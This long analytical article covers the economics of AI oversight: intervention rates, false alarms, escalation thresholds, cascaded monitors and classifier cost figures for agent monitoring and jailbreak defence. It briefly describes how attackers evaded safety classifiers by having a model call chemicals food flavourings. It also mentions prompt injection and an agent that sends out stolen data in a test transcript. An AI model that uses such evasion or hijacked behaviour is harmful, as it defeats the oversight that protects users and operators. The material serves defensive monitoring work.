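# How often an AI oversight mechanism should intervene, and who pays for each intervention

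## What counts as an intervention, and how to count the rate

An AI agent is a program built on a large language model that carries out tasks by using software tools to take actions such as editing files, running commands and sending messages. Some of these actions can do harm. An agent may misread an instruction and delete the wrong records, or follow a malicious instruction planted in a web page, an attack known as prompt injection. Companies that run agents therefore use oversight mechanisms. An oversight mechanism is any arrangement of software or people that checks what an AI system does and can act on it. Every such mechanism intervenes at some rate, even if no one chose that rate.

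An agent could ask its user before every action or never ask at all. If it always asks, nothing happens without the user's consent, but the user spends the day answering questions, nearly all of them about harmless actions. If it never asks, it can work through the night at full speed, but the user may not learn until morning that it deleted records. Real products come close to both extremes. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, long asked by default before it ran commands or changed files, but it also has a setting that skips the questions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions start in that setting. Anything between the extremes requires a decision about how often to interrupt, and somebody bears the burden of each interruption.

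### Watching, stopping and asking

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as monitoring an AI system's operation and output, and intervening when judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. In this framework, the frequency, effort and cost of intervening affect whether an intervention is feasible. The paper's broad list of interventions includes correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, escalating a decision and retraining the system.

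That list is too broad for counting, because a flag that nobody acts on doesn't change the agent's work. It helps to distinguish the monitor from the intervention. The monitor reads actions or outputs and scores or flags them. An intervention changes or delays what the AI system does, by blocking an action, asking a person a question, or pausing for review. The acts that people tend to group together as "oversight" differ in what they delay and what resources they use.

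| Act | What it delays | What it consumes |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Nothing, or every action slightly if the check comes first | Computing time on every action |
| Flagging | Nothing by itself | A place in somebody's queue |
| Blocking | The action, for good | A second attempt by the agent, or a failed task |
| Asking a person | The agent, until the person answers | The person's minutes and the user's waiting time |
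| Escalating to a stronger model | The agent, usually for seconds | The stronger model's computing time |
| Auditing afterwards | Nothing | Reviewers' time, plus any harm already done |

A monitor can watch an agent without delaying it, but may then detect a harmful action too late to stop it. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026), a study of monitors for web traffic, distinguishes a monitor that decides before a request reaches the application from one that reads a copy of the traffic. The second kind delays nothing, but by the time it detects an attack, the application has already served it. The first kind delays every request. In the latency test in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), a guard that checked each step of an agent took 1.57 seconds per step, compared with 3.75 seconds for the agent's own work. Another guard model, LlamaGuard-3-8B, took 0.15 seconds but returned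 only a verdict of safe or unsafe. An intervention rate leaves out this kind of delay because it affects every action, so it should be counted separately as an ongoing delay.

Timing also separates a block from an audit, which reviews an action after it has taken effect. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) point out in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that stolen data cannot be recovered, so a correct flag may come too late to be useful. They credit a monitor only if its first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. In one of their transcripts, the agent commits at message 25 to sending a password-stealing email and sends out the stolen data at message 68, so a flag at message 71 gets no credit. The median length of this window was 10 messages when a user had split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, and 2 messages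 for prompt injection. A human reviewer can't step in within two messages unless the agent pauses. *SARC* (2026) models the same trade-off, with auditing adding no delay per step but letting every violation happen. Its curves follow from the model's assumptions and are not empirical evidence of the trade-off.

Escalation means passing a case to a more expensive judge, either a stronger model or a person (machine-learning papers call it deferral). *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines it so that the agent stays suspended until that judge responds. The wait is short if the judge is a model, but if the judge is a person who is away, it can last until they return. Industry nonetheless uses human escalation widely. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed existing systems and found approval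 by a person during the run in 15 production systems, compared with 5 academic papers.

Herrmann (2025), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, treats intervention as a temporary change to an automated process, after which the automation resumes. For example, a driver halts a self-parking car while small children walk past, then lets it finish. Herrmann argues that intervention should be an exception, and that an organisation whose users must repeatedly intervene should replace or reconfigure the system. That is sound advice when the system keeps making the same mistake. But if the intervention rate is high because a monitor keeps stopping harmless actions, the organisation should reconfigure the monitor instead.

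A single action can trigger several of these responses in turn. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which a fast classifier flags an action and a slower pass of the same model reconsiders it. If the second pass agrees, the system blocks the action, tells the agent why, and lets it try another approach. The system stops and asks a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Counting flags, blocks or questions to the user would therefore give quite different totals for the same work.

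### The denominator

An intervention rate is the number of interventions divided by a total, such as all actions, all flagged actions or all sessions. The rate is meaningless unless the total is stated, because different totals can give very different rates. For example, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a walled-off area in which the agent may act freely. A second agent reviewed the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer route by itself after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

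Of all the agent's actions, the mechanism checked 7.2%, denied 0.07%, and interrupted a person over 0.03%. It denied about 1% of the actions it checked. OpenAI reports its approval rate both ways, as 99.1% of escalated actions and 99.93% of all actions. The second figure would rise if the agent took more trivial steps inside the sandbox, even if the reviewing agent's judgments stayed the same.

Users work in sessions, and a monitor has many chances to be wrong in each one. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) therefore defines the false alarm rate as the probability that the monitor raises an alarm at any step of a safe sequence. Per-session figures look much worse than per-action ones as a result. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions include a block at Gusto, a payroll company that uses Claude Code. In Anthropic's own internal traffic, the same kind of classifier blocked 0.4%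 of harmless actions. The two figures come from different users, so one can't be converted into the other.

A rate can also be measured over time. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that automatic checking gives nine times more working time between interruptions. That is a fair measure of relief for the user, but it would also improve if the agent worked more slowly, and it doesn't show whether the interruptions that disappeared were the ones that mattered. For reviewers, the useful figures are the number of cases per hour of reviewing time and how many of those cases turn out to be real.

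### Why most flags are false

Four quantities determine the answer to that last question. The base rate is the share of all actions that are dangerous before any check. The miss rate (or false negative rate) is the share of dangerous actions that the monitor lets through, and the false alarm rate (or false positive rate) is the share of harmless actions that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged actions that are dangerous. Most monitors give each action a score and flag any that score above a threshold, so lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

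At a hypothetical company, agents take 100,000 actions a day, in 500 sessions of 200 actions each, and 10 of the actions are dangerous. The company's monitor catches 90% of the dangerous actions and has a false alarm rate of 1%.

| Invented company, one day | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless actions | about 1,000 | about 98,990 | 99,990 |

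The monitor flags about 1,009 actions, of which 9 are dangerous. Its precision is 0.9%. Written out for a base rate *b*, a miss rate *m* and a false alarm rate *f*:

precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

With *b* at one in 10,000, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Catching all ten dangerous actions instead of nine would raise the invented company's precision only to 1%, while cutting the false alarm rate tenfold, to 0.1%, would raise it to about 8%. For half of the flags to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless action in 11,000. Overall accuracy is misleading here because the monitor classifies about 99% of the actions correctly, and a monitor that never flagged anything would classify about 99.99% correctly.

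Axelsson (1999) brought the argument into computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, crediting the underlying idea to earlier work by Matthews. The fallacy is ignoring the base rate. People who test positive on a 99% accurate test assume they are probably ill, although for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 the chance is about 1%. Axelsson imagined a small computer installation with 100,000 events a day and two intrusions. A detector that caught both intrusions but had a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 would raise 100 false alarms a day. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

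The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, compared that requirement with published tests, and several detectors missed it by a factor of ten to a thousand. Axelsson expected the security officer to stop believing the alarms well before false alarms became that frequent. He inferred this from research on power stations and other plants, since nobody had yet run the experiment in computer security.

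The same calculation applies to agent monitors today. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested a detector that caught 77% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flagged 19% of the rest. With attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was 7.6%, or 12 false alerts for every true one. With attacks in 0.1% of sessions, precision fell to 0.4%. On a test set made up half of attacks, the same detection and false alarm rates would yield a precision of 80%. Test sets of roughly that kind are common. In the evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples. Precision on a benchmark is therefore a very poor guide to precision in deployment. Precision also depends on the kind of harmless activity. At the same 2% attack rate, it was 11.7% when the harmless sessions were ordinary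 ones and 3.9% when they all came from a set built to be hard to tell from attacks.

Pramod and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting the share of attacks caught while the monitor flags fewer than 10% of harmless transcripts. This share does not depend on the base rate, but with a 10% limit the invented company's monitor could still stop about 49 harmless sessions a day.

In practice, the inputs to the formula are uncertain. Anthropic measured its false alarm rate on 10,000 real actions, but its 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions. That is about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be 10% or 30%. The base rate is usually the least certain of the three inputs, because nobody counts the dangerous actions that go unnoticed.

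The choice of denominator also affects how precise the monitor appears. Suppose the invented company's ten dangerous actions fall in ten different sessions. The base rate is then 0.01% per action but 2% per session. If false alarms occur independently, a harmless session of 200 actions has an 87% chance of at least one, so the monitor flags about 434 of the 500 sessions. Precision per session is 2.3%, barely above the 2% that picking sessions at random would achieve. Precision per action is lower, at 0.9%, but a flagged action is about 90 times as likely to be dangerous as an average one. Real false alarms tend to cluster in particular sessions, so the monitor would flag fewer sessions than this calculation suggests. Still, a company that paused a whole session at the first flag would pause nearly every session.

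### What the invented company pays

Whether a precision of 0.9% is tolerable depends on the costs of reviews, delays and missed dangerous actions. At the invented company, a human review takes two minutes and costs $2. If an agent has to wait for the review, its user loses ten minutes, worth $10. Each dangerous action that goes through does $5,000 of harm.

At these invented prices, an agent that never asks costs the company $50,000 a day in harm. An agent that asks about every action needs more than 3,300 hours of review a day. If each question delays a user separately, asking costs $1.2 million a day, 24 times the harm it could prevent even if reviewers never erred. The monitor's 1,009 flags would take about 34 hours to review, and a reviewer working without a break would come across a dangerous action about every three hours and 45 minutes.

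## Setting the threshold from the costs of errors and reviews

The invented company's monitor raises about 1,009 flags a day, and the company could review all, some or none of them. Whether to review a given action depends on four numbers: the probability *p* that the action is dangerous, the loss *L* if a dangerous action goes through, the chance *h* that a reviewer stops a dangerous action, and the full cost *c* of one review.

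### The break-even rule

If nobody reviews the action, the company expects to lose *pL*. If somebody does, the company pays *c* for certain, and it still loses *L* when the action is dangerous and the reviewer misses it, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *h*). A review is therefore worth its cost when

*c* + *p*(1 − *h*)*L* < *pL*

Moving the terms in *p* to one side gives the escalation rule:

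escalate when *p* × *L* × *h* > *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* / (*h* × *L*)

Suppose the invented company's reviewers stop 80% of the dangerous actions they see. *L* is $5,000, so reviewing a dangerous action saves $4,000 on average. A $2 review is then worth its cost when *p* is above 0.05%, or one in 2,000. The $2 figure applies to jobs that run overnight, when nobody is waiting for the agent. During the day, the user's ten-minute wait adds $10, so *c* is $12 and the threshold rises to 0.3%, about one in 330. A company that leaves its users' time out of *c* will interrupt them more often than they would choose. The same rule applies if the judge is a stronger model instead of a person, though *c* is then mainly the cost of computing time.

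These thresholds are low enough that an action 99% likely to be harmless is still worth asking about. The average action at the company has a *p* of 0.01%, so asking about everything loses money at either price. But the average flagged action has a *p* of 0.9%, which is above both thresholds, so a precision below 1% is good enough here. Reviewing every flag would cost about $12,100 a day, including delays, and prevent $36,000 of harm.

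By Bayes' rule, an action's probability of being dangerous, *p*, rises from the base rate to the 0.3% threshold only if what the monitor saw is about 30 times as likely to come from a dangerous action as from a harmless one. For the overnight threshold, five times as likely is enough. A monitor's raw score doesn't give *p* directly, so somebody has to estimate it from how often past actions with that score turned out to be dangerous.

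The threshold also depends on the value of what the action could destroy. If an agent is about to delete a scratch file worth $50, a $12 review pays only if *p* exceeds 30%. If it is about to delete a $500,000 customer database, the threshold falls to 0.003%. That is below the base rate, so the company should review every such deletion, whatever the monitor's score. A single threshold for all actions would trigger too many reviews for scratch files and too few for databases.

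Even among actions with the same *L*, an average can mislead. Suppose the invented company sorts its flags by score and finds the following.

| Invented company's flags | Number per day | Dangerous | *p* | Expected saving per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring | 100 | 6 | 6% | $240 |
| Middling | 200 | 2 | 1% | $40 |
| Low-scoring | 709 | 1 | 0.14% | $5.64 |

At $12 each, reviews of low-scoring flags cost more than they save. Reviewing all 1,009 flags leaves the company about $23,900 a day better off than reviewing none, but reviewing only the 300 higher-scoring flags leaves it $28,400 better off. At the overnight price of $2 a review, all 1,009 flags are worth reviewing.

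### A fixed number of reviews

The 300 worthwhile reviews take ten hours. If the company has one reviewer, who can manage 200 cases in a day, it should review the high-scoring flags and half of the middling ones. One more review would then save $40 and cost $12, so the company loses $28 for every slot it lacks. Economists call this figure the shadow price of the budget. Writing it as λ, the rule becomes

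escalate when *p* × *L* × *h* > *c* + λ

With λ at $28, the threshold rises from 0.3% to 1%. At that shadow price, another 100 reviews a day would be worth $2,800, but any beyond that would add nothing because only low-scoring flags would remain. With capacity for 400 reviews a day, λ falls to zero and the company should leave 100 slots empty. These figures assume that *h* is constant, although reviewers tend to miss more as their load grows.

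Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019), in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*, proved the general version for a classifier that may decline to answer on a limited share of cases. Apart from ties, the best rule under a cap is the same as the best rule under some fixed penalty per refusal. When many cases tie at the cut-off, the best rule picks among them at random, as the invented company would have to do with its middling flags. The penalty isn't known in advance, so it has to be estimated from data. Unlabelled data is enough for this step, because finding the score that only 0.2% of actions exceed doesn't require knowing which actions were dangerous. With 100,000 unlabelled actions, however, the safety margin in the proof is nearly 10 percentage points, which is far too wide for such a small cap.

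### From Chow's reject option to learning to defer

The escalation rule goes back to work on pattern recognition. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for a system that may reject a case instead of classifying it, and related the error rate to the rejection rate. In the usual version, an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a fixed loss *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes and *c* at 0.2, where the classifier answers only if it is more than 80% sure of one class. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a more general rule, which is to reject whenever the expected loss from answering is at least *c*. If the expected loss is *pL*, this is the escalation rule with *h* equal to 1.

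Under Chow's rule, a classifier decides the clear cases and refers the doubtful ones to someone else. Oversight can be divided the same way when the monitor can block an action outright. If blocking a harmless action costs the invented company $200 in failed work, letting an action through is cheapest when the probability of harm is below 0.3%, asking for review is cheapest from there to about 16%, and blocking without asking is cheapest above that.

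A fixed rejection cost doesn't account for what happens after the model rejects a case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed learning to defer, in which a model learns when to pass a case on based partly on how well the next decision-maker handles it. The paper proved that using a fixed rejection cost is the special case in which that decision-maker has the same loss on every case. It gives the example of a model that detects skin cancer but is poor at detecting one rare, unpigmented kind. If deferral depended only on the model's confidence, those cases would go to the doctor, but the model should answer them itself if the doctor is even worse at them.

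*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives an exact condition for deferral. When all mistakes cost the same, the system should defer if the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right on the case. A charge for the expert's time can be added to the loss. Because the condition depends on the expert's accuracy on each case, the escalation rule needs a separate *h* for each kind of action. If the invented company's reviewers stop 90% of bad deletions but only 10% of subtle configuration errors, a $12 review is worth its cost when the probability of an error is above 0.27% for deletions and above 2.4% for configuration changes.

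Reviewers can also stop harmless actions by mistake. If they do so 1% of the time and each mistake costs $200, these mistakes add about $2 to the average cost of a review, which raises the daytime threshold from 0.3% to 0.35%. If they do so 10% of the time, the threshold rises to about 0.8%.

Mozannar and Sontag also showed why training the classifier first and adding the deferral rule later can be a mistake. In their toy example, the data contain two groups, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. A simple classifier trained on both groups fits neither well. If the classifier and the deferral rule are trained together, the rule can send the larger group to the expert, and the classifier only has to fit the smaller one. By the same logic, a monitor is most useful if it is good at catching what its reviewers miss.

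A drawback of these methods is that they need records of what the expert decided on many cases with known answers. Madras and colleagues simulated their decision-makers because real records were hard to get, and Mozannar and Sontag used simulated experts for part of their tests. The underlying calculation has changed little since. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (Liu, Regol and colleagues, 2026) still uses a loss that adds one unit for a wrong answer to the cost of obtaining the answer.

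### Paying for watching

The escalation rule prices a review but not the monitoring that comes before it. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, price the two separately. They studied small language models that ask needless questions, such as which draft to send when there is only one, and they simulated an overseer who watches some episodes and steps in when necessary. The overseer's burden is

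*B* = (*W* + 2*I*) / *N*

where *N* is the number of episodes, *W* the number watched and *I* the number of interventions. An intervention thus costs twice as much as watching. The overseer watches less as trust in the model grows. Trust drops to zero after an intervention and recovers by a tenth after each clean episode.

Under this formula, much of the burden can remain after most failures have been eliminated. In one run with Microsoft's Phi-4 model, the overseer watched 61 of 200 episodes and intervened in 10, for a burden of 0.405. After the researchers modified the model, total failures fell from 28 to 10 and interventions from 10 to 5. The burden fell by only 28%, because trust recovered slowly and the overseer kept watching.

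As a target, though, the formula has a serious gap because it leaves out failures in unwatched episodes, so an overseer who never looked would have a burden of zero. Zavattari and colleagues report total failures, including unwatched ones, alongside the burden, but they give a different reason, which is that human annotators checked the overseer's verdicts and not the burden itself. They also point out that the formula weights every intervention equally, although acting on an ambiguous request is a worse error than asking a needless question.

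The full daily cost also includes monitoring, on top of reviews and the harm from dangerous actions that still get through. If the invented company's monitor costs one cent per action, monitoring costs $1,000 a day. The 300 worthwhile reviews cost $3,600, and the remaining harm averages $18,000, for a total of $22,600, compared with $50,000 with no oversight. The $1,000 is the same wherever the company sets the threshold, so it affects whether to run the monitor at all but not which flags to review.

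### When an accurate alarm does not help

A company can measure how well its monitor detects trouble without learning *h*, or what an intervention breaks. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model to predict when an agent's run would fail. Given one failing and one successful run, the critic rated the failing one riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last step or warned the agent. On a question-answering benchmark, the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64% to 38.5% even with the least harmful variant of the intervention. The success rate of another agent, GLM-4.7, did not fall with its best variant.

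Interventions rescue some failing runs and derail some that would have succeeded. Let *q* be the share of runs that fail without intervention, *r* the share of those that intervention rescues, and *d* the share of successful runs that it derails. The change in the success rate is *qr* − (1 − *q*)*d*, so intervention helps only when

*q* > *d* / (*r* + *d*)

Vasudev and colleagues propose estimating these rates on 50 tasks before deployment. In a household-robot simulation, their pilot gave an *r* of 12% and a *d* of 56%, so at least 82% of runs had to be failing for intervention to help. About 89% were failing, and in the full test the success rate rose by 2.8 percentage points. Their interventions were crude, and a careful human reviewer might derail far fewer runs. But the calculation should include *d* even when it is small, because most runs in a working product succeed and could therefore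 be derailed.

The chance of rescue also varies between runs that look equally risky. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed agents to the same point and tried each available option from there: continuing, handing over to an expert, or quitting. Among states with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting was best in 48%. No threshold on the risk score can separate these two groups. Better calibration doesn't help either, because it changes the scores but not their order.

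Training the monitor to predict the value of intervening instead of the risk of failure did help. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, this cut the average loss compared with the best choice from 0.51 to 0.09. On 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 as the stronger model, their controller handed over in 35% of tasks and succeeded in 45%, while a controller based on failure risk handed over in 48% and succeeded in 37%. The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks.

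Evaluating retries requires a further control, because a second attempt may succeed by luck. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) therefore recommends comparing actions at equal numbers of attempts. Otherwise an alarm that triggers retries can get credit for improvements that random retries would also have produced.

### RESCUE

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) ran a particularly strict test of monitors for robot arms. They saved the state of simulated robots throughout 1,562 runs and replayed 128,340 branches from the saved states to see what each response would have achieved. They then asked whether acting on a monitor's alarms lowered the cost of completing a task compared with never intervening. The main response in this cost comparison was to stop the robot, reset it and start again.

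None of the 15 pairings of a real monitor with a test set showed a lower cost than never intervening, although 61 of their 75 results on five standard measures of detection and timing were favourable. Five pairings did better than random alarms raised at the same rate, but this is weak evidence of usefulness, because a monitor that the researchers had deliberately inverted also did better than random alarms on all four of its test sets.

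One monitor raised an alarm when a robot had stopped making progress. On one of the two main test sets, about 14% of runs failed. The monitor caught 88% of these failures, but so late that stopping early saved only about 0.09 of the cost of a reset per failure caught. Each false alarm cost about 1.24 times as much as a reset, including the repeated attempt, so it cancelled the savings from about 14 caught failures. The monitor would have broken even at a false alarm rate of 1.01%, but its actual rate was 7.25%. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would have broken even at only 2% to 3.3% on the two main test sets.

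Thresholds chosen to minimise cost did no better. In five of eight configurations, the threshold with the lowest cost never raised an alarm on the test runs. A gentler response, in which the robot backed off and tried again from where it was, cut the excess cost to between a third and a thirteenth of its previous level, but still wasn't clearly better than not intervening. Intervening did reduce cost in some tests with deliberately weakened robots, including one where 34% of runs failed.

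These results don't apply directly to dangerous actions. Every failure in RESCUE was a robot running out of time, so stopping early saved time but prevented no damage. At the invented company, sending a dangerous action to a reviewer saves $4,000 on average and a wasted review costs $12, so one catch pays for more than 300 false alarms. RESCUE is a better guide to monitors that stop agents to save time or computing.

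### Learn then Bet

*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor meant to save computing by stopping coding agents when they seem bound to fail. The monitor learns simple combinations of warning signs, such as repeated failed actions and tool errors. At every step it updates a score, which rises when a combination is present and falls when none is. It stops the run when the score reaches 100, but never before step 50.

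Here, an intervention means stopping a run, and the researchers judge it by whether the run would have succeeded if left alone. Of 120 test runs, 98 would have failed and 22 would have succeeded. The monitor stopped 32 runs, an intervention rate of 27%, and 29 of those would have failed. The other three would have succeeded, so the false alarm rate was 3 out of 22, or 13.6%. With so few successful runs, the actual false alarm rate could plausibly be between about 5% and 33%.

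Stopping early saved 34.5% of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Among the runs that continued, the success rate rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, and tokens per solved task fell by about 24%. But the number of solved tasks also fell, from 22 to 19. On these figures, the monitor loses money if a solved task is worth more than about two and a half times the average spending on tokens per solved task without it.

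The high failure rate made it easier for the monitor to stop failing runs. Stopping 32 runs at random would have caught about 26 failing ones, only three fewer than the monitor caught. That gap is small enough to be luck, though random stops might not have saved as many tokens. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that another early-stopping method, FailFast–RestartSmart, cut token use by 14.6% to 20.4% at a 5% false alarm rate. Token savings should always be reported with a false alarm rate, since a monitor can save more tokens just by stopping more runs.

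### When *L* and *p* are guesses

Few companies know *L* to within a factor of two, and *p* depends on a base rate that nobody can observe fully. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) avoids using either the probabilities or the costs by limiting how many cases the system may reject.

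But the company doesn't need exact values, because the decision depends only on whether an action falls above or below the threshold. It can vary its guesses and see whether the decision changes.

| If *L* is | Bar for *p* at $12 a review | Invented company's flags worth reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 3% | 100 high-scoring |
| $5,000 | 0.3% | 300 high-scoring and middling |
| $50,000 | 0.03% | All 1,009 |

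The high-scoring flags are worth reviewing in every row. The middling ones are worth reviewing if *L* is above $1,500, and the low-scoring ones only if it is above about $10,600. Anywhere between those two figures, the company should review the same 300 flags, so it doesn't need to settle whether *L* is $3,000 or $8,000. Only the product of *p* and *L* matters, so the company's estimates of *p* have the same leeway. They could all be half their true values, or three times their true values, without changing the decision. But if the estimates of *p* and *L* are both too high or both too low, the errors multiply.

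Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues checked the stalled-progress monitor in this way. They counted a typical successful run as the equivalent of 0.05 to 0.5 resets, and the monitor did worse than never intervening at every value they tried.

A company that can't put a price on a review or a loss can instead set a maximum error rate for the cases the system decides alone, and then reject as few cases as possible. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) analyses this approach. The invented company could set a similar limit on the dangerous actions it lets through each day. Such a limit still implies a price. If it forces the company to review its low-scoring flags, the company will pay about $8,500 a day for an 80% chance of stopping one more dangerous action, or about $10,600 for each one stopped.

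## Referring doubtful cases to a stronger model

At the invented company, the 709 low-scoring flags aren't worth reviewing during the day because a person has to read each one. A stronger model could read them for about a cent each. In this arrangement, called a cascade, a cheap check runs on everything and a more expensive check runs only on what the cheap one flags.

### What a cascade costs

A check that takes little compute scores every action. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead, and those above it wait while a stronger model examines them. Only actions that the stronger model also flags go to a person, although some systems block them automatically instead.

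If the cheap check costs *c*₁, the stronger check costs *c*₂, and the cheap check escalates a share *r* of all actions, the mean cost per action is

*c*₁ + *r* × *c*₂

Suppose the invented company pays $0.0001 for each cheap check and $0.01 for each stronger one. For 100,000 actions a day, the cheap check costs $10, and running the stronger check on the 1,009 flagged actions costs about $10 more. The total is about $20 a day, compared with $1,000 for running the stronger check on every action. Nearly all the flags are false, so *r* is almost the same as the cheap check's false alarm rate. The number of dangerous actions therefore has very little effect on the computing bill, which depends on how often the cheap check flags harmless ones.

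The cascade also changes what reaches the reviewers. Suppose the stronger check keeps 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones.

| Invented company, one day | Cheap check alone | With the stronger check |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions sent to a person | 9 | about 8 |
| Harmless actions sent to a person | about 1,000 | about 50 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 14% |
| Reviewing time | 34 hours | 2 hours |
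| Reviews and delays at $12 each | $12,100 | $700 |

An action now reaches a person only if both checks flag it. This lowers the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.05%, so people see about 58 cases a day instead of 1,009. It also raises the miss rate from 10% to 19%, so about one more dangerous action gets through each day.

During the day, this saves the company about $11,400 in reviews and delays and gives up about $3,600 in prevented harm. The company ends up about $31,700 a day better off than with no reviews, compared with $28,400 when it reviewed the 300 highest-scoring flags. Overnight, when a review costs only $2, the saving shrinks to $1,900, which is less than the prevented harm it gives up. If the company has enough reviewers at that price, they should read every flag. The break-even review cost is about $3.80.

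Kisielewicz and colleagues use the term "benign budget" for the share of harmless traffic that the costlier tier can examine. With a 5% budget, that tier costs more in total than the fast one if each examination costs more than 20 fast calls, and with a 1% budget the threshold is 100 calls. The invented company is roughly at the second threshold, since it escalates about 1% of actions and its stronger check costs 100 times as much as its cheap one. At a higher price ratio, the stronger check would make up most of the computing bill, so the company would save more by reducing flags than by finding a cheaper first check.

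Human review is far more expensive than either check. One $12 review costs as much as 120,000 cheap checks, and computing accounts for only $20 of the roughly $720 the company spends on checking each day. The company could switch to a stronger check that costs ten times as much, adding $91 a day, and recover the money if reviewers then had eight fewer cases a day.

### Anthropic's classifiers against misuse

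Anthropic has published the overhead of two generations of checks on its Claude models. Both defend against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to give harmful information it would normally refuse to give. The main concern is information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation of these classifiers. One classifier read each prompt, and another scored the response as Claude wrote it, so the system could cut off a harmful response partway through. The researchers trained both on synthetic examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. They chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms below fixed limits. In automated tests, the share of jailbreaks that succeeded fell from 86% to less than 5%. However, the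 classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7% and caused about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, rebuilt the system in three steps. They first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the response together with the prompt. Attackers had evaded the old design by, for example, telling Claude to refer to chemicals as food flavourings, so that the response looked harmless on its own. The new classifier was harder to evade but needed 50% more computing.

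The researchers next built a cascade by putting a smaller classifier, which cost about a third as much to run, in front of an updated version of the large one. They set the smaller classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. Finally, they replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to a model's activations. Activations are the internal numbers that the model computes anyway while it writes, so the probe takes almost no extra computation.

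| Design | Share sent to the second stage | Relative compute | Share of production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | No second stage | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | No second stage | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier, then large | About 10% | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
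| Probe, then large classifier | About 5.5% | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The formula fits these figures well. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute, the cascade with a small classifier uses 1/3 + 10% × 1, or about 0.43 units. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, the same share Cunningham and colleagues report. With a probe that uses almost no compute, the total falls to about 0.055 units, an eightfold reduction that also matches the paper. Part of the overall saving came from updating the large classifier, which would have cut compute to a third by itself.

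Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the computing used for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The same check would add a larger percentage for a model that uses less computing.

The cascade also allows the first stage to flag exchanges much more readily. The probe escalates 5.5% of traffic and the system refuses 0.05%, so about 99% of the escalated exchanges go through. If the system refused everything above the probe's threshold, it would refuse about 110 times as many queries. Because the first stage only escalates, most of its false alarms use a little extra computing without causing a refusal.

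On a like-for-like comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% in Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design to 0.05%. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% is an increase in refusals measured on a sample of conversations with a chemical-weapons classifier, while the 0.05% is the refusal rate over a month of production traffic. The 0.05% also includes any refusals of really harmful queries.

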